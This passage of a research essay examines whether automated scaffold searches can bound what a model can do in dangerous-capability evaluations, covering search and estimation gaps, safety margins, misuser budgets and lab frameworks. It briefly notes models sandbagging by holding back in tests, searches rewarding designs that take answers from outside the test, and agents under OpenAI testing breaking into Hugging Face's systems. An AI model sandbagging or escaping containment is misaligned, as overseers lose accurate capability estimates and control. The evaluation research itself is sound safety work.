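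In these experiments, most of the tasks that could be solved with an evolved scaffold could also be solved with the starting one. Repeated attempts under the starting scaffold solved 49 of the 56 LawBench cases that the evolved scaffold could solve. But the starting scaffolds already worked reasonably well, and the tasks were short, with at most four model calls per HotpotQA question and 50 per AppWorld task. The share of newly solvable tasks could be much larger when tasks are long and small errors at each step add up, or when the starting scaffold hides something the model needs, as on ARC-AGI-3. A safety test may concern only a few dangerous tasks, and missing one of them could matter more than missing seven LawBench cases.

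An evaluator can get some idea of which situation applies by reading the failed attempts. If every attempt fails at the same point, as with the page that the *Blow Out* searches never found, a change to the scaffold may remove the obstacle. If attempts get through most of a long task but fail at different steps, the model may need only a check or a vote at each step. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the success rate per step from a random sample of steps before they ran the full task. An evaluator who can divide a dangerous task into steps could do the same, and so learn something even from a task that the model never completes.

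## Can the best design found be read as an upper bound?

A search returns a scaffold Ĥ and a score, which may be inflated by luck in picking the winner. The evaluator therefore retests Ĥ on fresh tasks to estimate its expected score J(M, Ĥ). Like any scaffold's expected score, J(M, Ĥ) is a lower bound on the ceiling C(M). An inability argument also needs a limit on how much better the model could do, which depends on the sources of any gap between J(M, Ĥ) and C(M).

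### Three parts of the gap

As before, C_S(M) is the ceiling within the method's search space. Let H* be the scaffold with the highest expected score among those the search tried. Then

C(M) − J(M, Ĥ) = [C(M) − C_S(M)] + [C_S(M) − J(M, H*)] + [J(M, H*) − J(M, Ĥ)]

None of the three bracketed terms can be negative. The first is the expression gap, the performance lost because the search space is limited. The second is the search gap, which exists when the method could have written a better scaffold but never did. The third is the estimation gap, which exists when the search tried a better scaffold but returned a different one because the scores were noisy.

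Suppose the ceiling is 80%, the best design the method can express would score 75%, the best design it tried would score 60%, and the design it returned would score 55%. A fresh test of the returned design would give about 55%. The evaluator could find the 60% by rerunning every design the search tried, but that would not reveal the 75% or the 80%.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how large the estimation gap can be. The paper compared three ways of designing scaffolds for AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with GPT-4.1 nano as the executor. Two were Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs. The third was random sampling, in which a model wrote 50 scaffolds independently from the same prompt and the one with the best score was kept. The searches used the 2024 questions, and the final tests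 used the 2025 questions.

With three runs per question, every search method lost more than ten points between the two years. A majority vote among the same model's answers lost only about five, so harder questions explain only part of the drop. The vote also scored higher on the 2025 questions than all three winning scaffolds. Gideoni and colleagues then changed random sampling to rerun the most promising scaffolds more often before picking a winner. The scaffold chosen this way beat the other search winners and did about as well as a vote among ten answers, so better measurement alone recovered a good part of the loss.

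To get the standard deviation of a score on AIME 2025 down to half a point, though, an evaluator would have to run each question more than 60 times, over 20 times as often as these searches usually do. Noise also affects which designs the search proposes next. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) points out that scores both guide the search and decide which scaffold it returns. Its method divides the evaluation budget between these two uses, and on average it matched or beat full evaluation with about half as many evaluations.

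The usual advice on choosing the best scaffold can also be wrong for a safety test. Gideoni and colleagues imagine one scaffold that always scores 20% and another that has a 90% chance of scoring 12% and a 10% chance of scoring 100% on each run. They prefer the consistent scaffold because it usually wins. But someone who runs the erratic one 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one perfect run, and can use that run if they can recognise a good result. An evaluator estimating the model's maximum capability should therefore keep the erratic scaffold.

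### The case for reading the result as near the ceiling

A method that writes scaffolds in Python can express any design, so in theory its expression gap is zero. The proposers improve with each new model, and Lee and colleagues thought their search became practical only when coding agents improved in early 2026. Some gains hold on new tasks, as HarnessCompass's did on 450 held-out software tasks. If this continues, the search gap should shrink with each generation of models, and careful retesting can address the estimation gap.

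*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) shows how far a search can improve cheaper agents. The team took three small open-weight models and seven routine jobs, such as auditing attendance records. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable Google model, read the failed attempts and rewrote the scaffold, with a budget of $20 per search. The team ran three searches for each combination of model and job, kept the scaffold with the best validation score and tested it on held-out tasks. The table shows four of the jobs. Gemini's own scores are from runs with the general scaffold that every search started from.

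| Job | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 26B, before and after | Qwen3-Coder 30B, before and after | Ministral 3 8B, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock alerts | 86.7% | 5.0% → 58.9% | 9.4% → 96.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Anomaly detection | 98.9% | 5.0% → 99.4% | 1.1% → 93.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Writing website tests | 85.7% | 9.9% → 98.1% | 31.4% → 93.6% | 0.4% → 22.3% |
| Managing a shop website | 76.7% | 1.1% → 45.6% | 1.1% → 24.4% | 5.6% → 5.6% |

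An evaluator who had tested Gemma only with the general scaffold would have concluded that it could do almost none of these jobs. The meta-agent also needed little human help. Neither hand-written advice on which repairs suit which failures nor examples of successful runs by stronger models consistently improved the results.

Gemma must be close to its ceiling on anomaly detection, because its score is near 100% and no scaffold can score higher than that. A search by itself can show that a model is near its ceiling only when the score is near the maximum, but inability arguments concern models with low scores.

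Ministral's zeros are closer to the results that matter for an inability argument. Yang and colleagues think that weaker models lack abilities that a scaffold cannot supply. They may be right, but the search rule could also explain the zeros. A new scaffold joins the pool only if it does better than its parent on a batch of tasks and then improves on earlier candidates. If no candidate solves any task, the pool never grows, and every iteration starts again from the original scaffold, however close one of the candidates came. The meta-agent keeps notes on past attempts, but the scores don't show it which ones made more progress. Ministral's cost per anomaly-detection task was $0.167 both before and after the search, which suggests that the search returned the starting scaffold or something very similar. Partial credit for completed steps would have let the search favor candidates that got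 further.

### Why expressing a design is not the same as finding it

*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) explains why a method that can express every design may still miss the best one. The formal space contains every possible candidate, but a particular system can arrive only at those in its reachable region, which depends on its proposer, starting point, feedback and budget. In a search over Python programs, the formal space is unlimited, but the reachable region contains only what the meta-agent might write in a few dozen tries.

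Even this region can be misleadingly large, because it includes every program with any chance of appearing. Shu therefore also defines a stricter region of candidates that the system reaches with at least some minimum probability. Suppose each proposal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a scaffold that lets the model do a dangerous task. A search with 60 independent proposals has about a 6% chance of producing such a scaffold, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 proposals. An evaluator with a normal budget will therefore probably never see the scaffold, even though the method can express it.

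More compute does not always let a search reach more designs. Shu notes that if a search enters a part of the space it cannot leave, every further step stays there. A scaffold search gets stuck this way if it accepts only improvements on its current best design and no single edit improves that design.

Shu tested these ideas on toy problems with 101 candidates each, few enough that the true best was known. Methods that could only improve locally or sample near their starting point reached the right region in about 21% of runs. Random sampling from all 101 candidates reached it in 99%, but only because the problems were so small. With 45 draws, random sampling has a 36% chance of finding the single best candidate, close to the 37% Shu measured. Sampling a third of all Python programs is impossible, so the toy problems show how local search can fail but don't offer a remedy for scaffolds.

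The paper is a single-author preprint and its theorems are simple, but they show what a researcher would have to prove to claim that a system has found the best design. The researcher would need to show that the system can reach every candidate, that it can reach the best one and searches well enough to find it, or that no candidate outside its reach does better. For scaffolds, the third option would mean proving that no untried program lets the model do the dangerous task, which is the conclusion the inability argument was meant to support.

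*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), another single-author preprint, has a similar problem. It derives lower and upper bounds on a model's ability. The lower bound comes from the behaviour that an evaluator has managed to elicit. The upper bound comes from a set of test problems, but the proof assumes near-optimal performance on each one, so the evaluator would already have to know how to elicit the model's best performance on all of them.

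### How a search gets stuck

Scaffold searches show several signs of stopping at local optima. One is that the result depends on the starting point. For example, Hu and colleagues' search scored 14 points higher on school mathematics when it started from an empty archive than when it started from hand-designed examples.

The result also depends on the proposer. Yang and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which allowed more iterations for the same money. But Flash diagnosed failures less accurately, wrote worse edits and produced worse final scaffolds. In *ReCreate*, too, GPT-5 mini was a weaker proposer than Claude Opus 4.5. If a better proposer finds a better scaffold for the same executor, the earlier result was not an upper bound. An evaluator who already uses the best proposer available cannot run this check, and a later proposer may still find a better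 scaffold.

Proposals also tend to repeat. When Yang and colleagues' meta-agent had no record of past edits, it kept rediscovering similar fixes. But in El and colleagues' searches, the number of questions solved by at least one design was highest when the meta-agent saw only the starting agents, and not its own earlier designs. Notes on failed edits may help a meta-agent avoid repeating them, while a long list of complete designs may only distract it. None of Yang and colleagues' successful scaffolds used sub-agents, and they could not tell whether the small models were unable to manage sub-agents or the meta-agent was unable to design a good arrangement.

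Agents that develop other agents also settle on a design too early. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), the weaker ones often built a minimal design and stopped, or committed to a flawed approach and spent their remaining iterations fixing trivial errors. The successful ones reasoned longer between tests and used the scorer sparingly.

Search budgets are small too. ReCreate's main experiments made two rounds of changes, each based on four tasks. Two rounds may have been too few, because in a separate test on one task at a time, scores rose steadily over up to four rounds. *Evo-Bench* had a much larger budget, but ran each experiment only once, from the same starting scaffold.

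### Five scaffolds, one model

ReCreate also compares five of the best open-source agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues. All five used GPT-4o, with scaffolds designed by people whose prompts, workflows and tools differed. The best agent solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all of them. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o was capable of solving the 37 issues that the best agent missed and another agent solved.

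But five scaffolds also give the model five attempts at each issue, so some of the 37 may come from the extra attempts. For example, a single scaffold that solves 108 issues every time and another 79 half the time would solve about 147 in an average run and about 184 at least once in five runs, which is also a difference of 37.

Other experiments suggest that agents do vary this much between runs. Wang and colleagues made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task under one scaffold, with test results, and solved 44% of the tasks that a single attempt had failed. In ReCreate's comparison, the other four scaffolds solved 37 (24%) of the 153 issues that the best one had failed. The models and tasks differ, but by this measure extra attempts could explain the whole gap.

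*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a closer check because it also used SWE-bench Lite. It ran each of three open-source agents ten times with the same settings. Each agent solved at least 1.5 times as many different issues across the ten runs as in an average run. ReCreate's best scaffold would need a factor of 1.25 over five runs to reach 184. The agents in the older study solved fewer issues per run, though, so repeated runs had more room to add to the total.

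The same study found that combining different agents adds more solved issues than repeating runs of one agent. A group of agents that solved 26.6% of the issues on average could solve 54.3% between them. The team chose agents by leaderboard score and did not require them to use the same model, so some of their variety may come from the models. Repeated attempts probably explain a large part of ReCreate's 37 issues, and differences between the scaffolds explain some of the rest. Running the best scaffold five times would show how much repetition explains. Either way, GPT-4o could solve at least 61% of the issues, while its best scaffold solved 49% in a single run.

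### When searches agree or stop improving

Similar final scores across several runs of the same search are evidence of an upper bound only if the runs have no limitation in common. They usually share a proposer, a starting scaffold and a search space.

When several search methods reach the same best result, the way the problem was formulated may be limiting them all, as happened with one of Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems. The goal was to prove the lowest possible bound for an inequality. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two simple sampling methods all reached 0.3521, slightly better than the previous record of 0.3523. The researchers then reformulated the problem by hand so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

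Disagreement between runs is more informative, because it proves that the worse runs did not find the best possible design. In El and colleagues' experiments with independent guesses, held-out scores had a spread of about eight points across three runs on both DROP and MGSM. Xu's three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol agreed much more closely, but they used the same starting scaffold and the same proposer. Agreement between searches with different proposers and starting scaffolds would be stronger evidence.

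A flattening curve of the best score so far does not prove that there is nothing left to find. The curve can also flatten because the search is stuck, or by chance. Suppose a search makes 60 independent proposals and measures each one perfectly. Each proposal is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 50% chance that the best one is among the first 30. If it is, the curve stays flat for the entire second half, even if the proposer could produce much better designs.

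Yang and colleagues based their budget on pilot searches, which had stopped improving after about $20 of spending. But several independent searches did better than one long search with the same total budget, so a long search could stop improving at a lower score than a new search would reach. Scores would also level off, and separate runs would agree, if the model held back when designing scaffolds or taking the tests. The estimates could then be falsely reassuring. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Exploration Hacking* about tests that train a model to bring out its abilities.

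### Random search and extrapolation

Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, learned to compare their methods with random search. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) cites studies from that field in which random search was a strong baseline, and warns against mistaking differences between runs for progress in methods. Several teams have also compared scaffold searches with random search. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the random-sampling scaffold 49% of the time, so the more elaborate search had no clear advantage. El and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also found that independent proposals did about as well as some structured searches. However, Wang and colleagues got large gains from revising scaffolds during long games.

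If a search algorithm ties with random sampling, this suggests that something other than the algorithm is limiting the score, and that the evaluator should look at the proposer, the prompt or the measurements. Both methods could still be well below the ceiling.

Because random sampling draws independent proposals, it also supports a statistical bound that other searches do not. If none of 50 proposals has a true score above some danger level, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of this proposer's scaffolds exceed it. The share could still be 1%, in which case someone who generates 300 scaffolds has a 95% chance of getting at least one that exceeds the level. The bound also applies only to this proposer with this prompt, and only if the scores are reliable.

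Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate rare floods, goes further and estimates the largest value a process could produce. A standard model describes how far scores rise above a high threshold u, with a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit at

u − σ/ξ

Suppose an evaluator has 60 independent scaffolds and fits the model to the 12 that score above 40%, getting σ = 5 points and ξ = −0.25. The estimated limit is 40 + 20 = 60%. With 12 scores, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√12, or 0.22. Lowering ξ by one standard error puts the limit at 51%, and raising it by one puts the limit above 100%. The evaluator would need about 225 scores above the threshold, and so more than 1,100 scaffolds, to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

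The estimate also assumes that all the scaffolds come from one fixed process. A search that learns from earlier designs breaks this assumption, and a new proposer starts a new process with its own limit. None of the scaffold comparisons described above includes such an estimate. Gideoni and colleagues came closest when they resampled their results on mathematical problems to estimate how often simple sampling would match ShinkaEvolve at each budget. Resampling can never give a score above the best one observed, so it cannot be used to estimate a ceiling.

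### Adding a safety margin

An evaluator can also add a margin to the best score found instead of estimating the ceiling. With a margin of 20 points, a model that reaches 30% after a search would count as unable to do a task only if the danger level were above 50%. This assumes that no better scaffold would add more than 20 points. Earlier experiments in which someone knew of a better scaffold for the same model give some idea of how far searches have fallen short.

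| Search and test | Scaffold from the search | Better scaffold | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 81.8%, hand-built ForgeCode (not reproduced) | 5 points |
| Meta Agent Search on MGSM, GPT-3.5 | 53.4% | 67.5%, same method with an empty archive | 14 points |
| Xu's search on five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.2% | 54.8%, Codex | 18 points |
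| Best automatic method on stock-price problems, GPT-5 | about 63% | 96.5%, hand-built by Jwalapuram and colleagues | about 33 points |

A margin of 20 points would have covered the first three cases but not the fourth. These cases don't show how often large shortfalls occur, since people mostly report a shortfall when they notice one. Each figure is also a minimum, because a better scaffold may exist.

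Evaluators could collect figures like these specifically to set a margin, which is not why these were collected. They could take tasks for which people have already built a very good scaffold, start the search from a basic one, and measure how far its best design falls short of the human-built one. After repeating this on many tasks, they could choose a margin that covers, say, 95% of the shortfalls. The margin would apply to a dangerous task only if the search works about as well there as on the practice tasks. Ministral's zeros suggest checking this first on tasks where the starting scaffold solves nothing.

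## Can a search stand in for what a capable misuser would build?

A misuser will not reach a model's ceiling either, because they have limited skill, money and time and must settle for the best scaffold they can build or download. An evaluator can therefore make a smaller claim than a full inability argument, namely that a particular kind of adversary, with particular resources, could not get the model to do the dangerous task. To support this claim, a search only has to do at least as well as the adversary would, even if better scaffolds exist.

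### What OpenAI and AISI commit to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company decides whether a model needs extra safeguards, aims for tests that approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model. OpenAI therefore commits to testing at the model's highest settings, with a version that almost never refuses, and with the best scaffolds available at the time. The effort also depends on the access an adversary would have. For example, if OpenAI planned to release a model's weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model.

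The framework's danger levels imply different adversaries. For biological and chemical weapons, the "High" level concerns help for novices with a basic technical background, and the more severe "Critical" level includes help for experts. For cyberattacks, the Critical level includes what a model with tools can do without human help, so that definition covers the scaffold as well as the model.

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the point of such tests is to put an upper bound on what a model can do.

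The objection identifies a real gap. Before each release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate danger. If the model stays below those scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability. Because the test results are a lower bound on what the model can do, they support that conclusion only if the danger scores are set low enough to allow for what a better scaffold would add. OpenAI writes that it accounts for this uncertainty, but it gives no figure for the margin it leaves. It also promises to reassess its tests "as needed" when elicitation improves, without naming an interval or an event that would trigger a new test.

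This wording dates from April 2025 and may soon change. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 on how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds and linked to the 2025 version.

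AISI also matches elicitation to the adversary, distinguishing malicious actors by their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the field (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers), and their access to compute. Its checklist for elicitation experiments asks researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot, guard against leaked test data, and find and fix egregious failures. The researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments.

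Automated search makes technical ability matter less. Lee and colleagues' search needs a coding agent, a set of tasks with a scorer and a few hours, so someone who couldn't write a good scaffold can pay for one. Search is less able to replace knowledge of the field, because in many dangerous fields no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. An evaluator who runs a search against an automatic scorer may therefore be giving the imagined novice a way to judge answers that a real novice lacks.

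### What $36 of compute can do

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an imagined adversary could improve an agent on a fixed budget. The budget was eight hours on an H100, a processor that data centres use for AI, which cost less than $36.

The main test used InterCode CTF, a set of "capture the flag" exercises from a competition for high-school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. The executor was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model. Wei and colleagues allowed no outside help, neither a stronger model nor human expertise, because they wanted to measure the risk that comes from the model itself. The adversary could spend the budget in five ways:

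- make more attempts at each task;
- allow more rounds of interaction in each attempt;
- have the model revise the task prompt after each failed attempt;
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks;
- search for a better workflow with a version of Meta Agent Search, in which the executor was also the meta-agent.

A single attempt under the starting scaffold solved 58% of the 36 held-out tasks on average. The best use of the budget raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%. Revising the prompt after each failure helped most, but more attempts or rounds also helped a lot.

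Most of the gain came from the extra attempts. The baseline gets one attempt, whereas the budget allows up to 15 rounds of prompt revision. An average of 7.3 tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts without revision, compared with 6.7 after ten rounds with it. Revision therefore added about half a solved task. Its effect may be somewhat larger, because the runs with revision were by chance a task behind after the first attempt, before any prompt had changed. Revision nearly eliminated failures in which the model wrote its output in a format the scaffold could not read.

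The workflow search found designs that beat the starting one, but scores varied a lot from one design to the next. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, since the meta-agent saw only each design's success rate on the practice tasks. Testing one design took about two of the eight hours in the budget, so the search could try only about three designs, while Hu and colleagues' searches tried 25 or 30. The search also left compute for at most three attempts at each held-out task, compared with 33 for an adversary who skipped it. Three designs from a 32-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about what a strong coding agent would find, but a misuser with $36 would clearly do better to spend it on repeated attempts.

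An adversary cannot always retry, such as when a login page locks the account after a few failures. The adversary then has to improve the agent in advance on practice tasks. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts raised the held-out score, though it used 7.1 of the eight hours. Training for twice as long raised the single-attempt score on the practice tasks but made the model's attempts more alike, so it solved fewer tasks over many attempts.

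Wei and colleagues also compared their test with published assessments. OpenAI's report on o3 counted success within 12 attempts and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet within 30, but neither included prompt revision, fine-tuning or workflow search. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. The 40% figure comes from easy tasks and an old model, so it is a poor guide to how much today's models would gain.

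### When the score keeps rising

With more capable models, the score may keep rising beyond the token budgets evaluators usually set. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study led by AISI researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual. They used the same simple ReAct scaffold in every run, which summarised the conversation when it grew long and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

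The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the limit in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
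| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Gains on the software benchmarks were small, partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. On HealthBench, even 600 times the usual budget hardly helped.

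McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models in that test were still improving at the limit. To decide this, the researchers computed the rate of improvement over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points, and a model counts as still improving if g is at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to pass. Each model made 355 attempts, so it passes if two of them first succeed in the second half of the budget. All ten models passed, so the scores had probably not levelled off, but the test doesn't show how much further they could have risen.

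Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved tasks that older models could not and solved them more consistently. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a budget large enough for last year's model is large enough for this year's.

How the adversary divides the budget also matters. At the limit, splitting the tokens among ten shorter attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the average from 66% to 72% but lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6.

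McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model got no feedback. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the adversary could check the answers. An adversary can test software by running it but may have no way to test expert advice.

The researchers recommend reporting a model's capability as a function of compute. The low end of the curve shows what people with little money could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. They call their results a conservative lower bound because they used a single scaffold and simple methods.

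A scaffold search can be added to such a curve. Suppose an adversary has a total budget B and spends F of it on a search, which returns the scaffold Ĥ_F. The rest goes on attempts. If J also depends on the compute left for attempts, the adversary's best expected score is

R(B) = max over F from 0 to B of E[ J(M, Ĥ_F, B − F) ]

With F = 0, the adversary uses the best scaffold they already have. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this is the right choice with a budget of $36, but a larger budget makes a search more worthwhile. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, everyone else can use it with F = 0, so R(B) can rise even for adversaries whose budget hasn't changed.

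### How a misuser differs from a search

A search may overstate what a typical misuser could achieve, because an evaluator has some advantages over a misuser. A developer can test a version of the model that almost never refuses, while a misuser with ordinary access has to get past refusals and monitoring. A developer can also use its newest unreleased model as the meta-agent.

But there may be many misusers, and the luckiest or most skilled of them determines the harm. If N misusers each run the same kind of search as the evaluator, independently and with the same budget, then each of the N + 1 searches is equally likely to find the best scaffold. The chance that at least one misuser beats the evaluator is

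N / (N + 1)

which is 90% for nine misusers. An evaluator who runs m searches comes out ahead with probability m / (m + N), so a 95% chance against nine misusers takes 171 searches. How much this matters depends on how much the results vary. A lead of less than a point, as between Xu's searches with GPT-5.6 Sol, would seldom matter, but one of eight points, about the spread between some of El and colleagues' runs, could take a model past a danger level.

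Misusers can also combine models. The definition of the ceiling excludes scaffolds that call a stronger model, and Wei and colleagues excluded outside help, but misusers have no reason to respect these limits. They could have a stronger model from another company write the scaffold, or send it the harmless parts of the task. An evaluator who wants to know how much harm is possible should allow such combinations and also test the other models alone to see what the new one adds.

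People also find designs that searches miss, as Jwalapuram and colleagues did on the stock-price problems. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this, because the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive" when the automated tests leave doubt. A deep dive may include attempts by human experts and tests by independent organisations.

An evaluator could also offer outsiders prizes for getting a model to solve listed tasks, much as companies pay bug bounties for reported security flaws. Prizes would bring in people with different ideas, whereas repeating one search mostly repeats the same ideas. But a search leaves a record of how many designs it tried and what they cost. If nobody claims a prize, the evaluator doesn't know whether the task was too hard or few people tried. The evaluator would also have to let outsiders work on dangerous tasks with a model that doesn't refuse, or use harmless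 substitutes.

### The danger of the search itself

A search for dangerous abilities that tests 60 scaffolds on 71 tasks, with five attempts each, takes 21,300 runs of autonomous agents. The search favours any design that raises the score, including one that gets its answers from outside the test environment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Isolation also makes the test less realistic, because a misuser's agent could look things up online.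 The winning scaffold is itself a working tool for misuse, so the evaluator has to protect it as carefully as the model.

### Writing the claim down

A claim about a particular adversary is useful only if the reader can tell who it covers and when it stops holding. It has to state the adversary's skills and access, the budget (including whether it covers the search), the search method and its meta-agent, and the date. Here is an example for an imaginary model M, with invented figures:

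> As of 1 October 2026, a programmer with no security training but with ordinary paid access to M and up to $10,000 for compute, including the search, will solve fewer than 20% of the 40 tasks in the test suite, however many attempts the budget allows. The evaluator ran five independent searches for a scaffold on separate practice tasks, each with that budget and with the strongest publicly available coding agent as meta-agent. The evaluator also tested two public scaffolds. The best of the seven scaffolds solved 5% of the test tasks in a fresh run. On practice tasks for which experts had built scaffolds, the same search scored no more than 10 points below the experts' scaffolds in 95% of cases. The claim expires on 1 April 2027, or sooner if a newer meta-agent or a published scaffold beats the search by more than 10 points on the practice tasks.

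The measured 5% plus the 10-point margin gives 15%, which is below the danger level of 20%. The margin is the weakest part of the claim, because the practice tasks may not resemble the dangerous ones. The five searches also match the effort of only five such programmers. The claim doesn't cover a state agency with a thousand times the budget, or anyone who can fine-tune M.

### Why the claim expires

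A better scaffold can't overturn a finding that a model has an ability. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra does reach it "with the right tools and access". If OpenAI had instead concluded that Astra fell short, a better scaffold could have overturned that result without any change to the model's weights.

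A claim that sets a budget in dollars also weakens as compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute halved every year, a claim that covers $10,000 of compute today would cover only $5,000 of compute a year from now and $2,500 a year after that. Better meta-agents are harder to allow for. A claim made in 2025 would have relied on searches that predate Meta-Harness, so it might no longer hold.

An evaluator could measure how fast better search raises a model's score by running this year's best search on last year's model. Suppose the old model scores eight points higher than it did last year because the meta-agent is better. If a new claim leaves 12 points of room and progress continues at the same pace, the claim should last about 18 months. The pace could well increase, so a cautious evaluator would choose a shorter period. AISI similarly hopes that elicitation experiments can give an inexpensive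 forecast of what future models will be able to do.

If a developer offers a model only through its own service, it can run the search again after a claim lapses, and add safeguards or restrict access if the result has changed. If it has published the weights, it can't take them back, so its claim would have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even against scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet.
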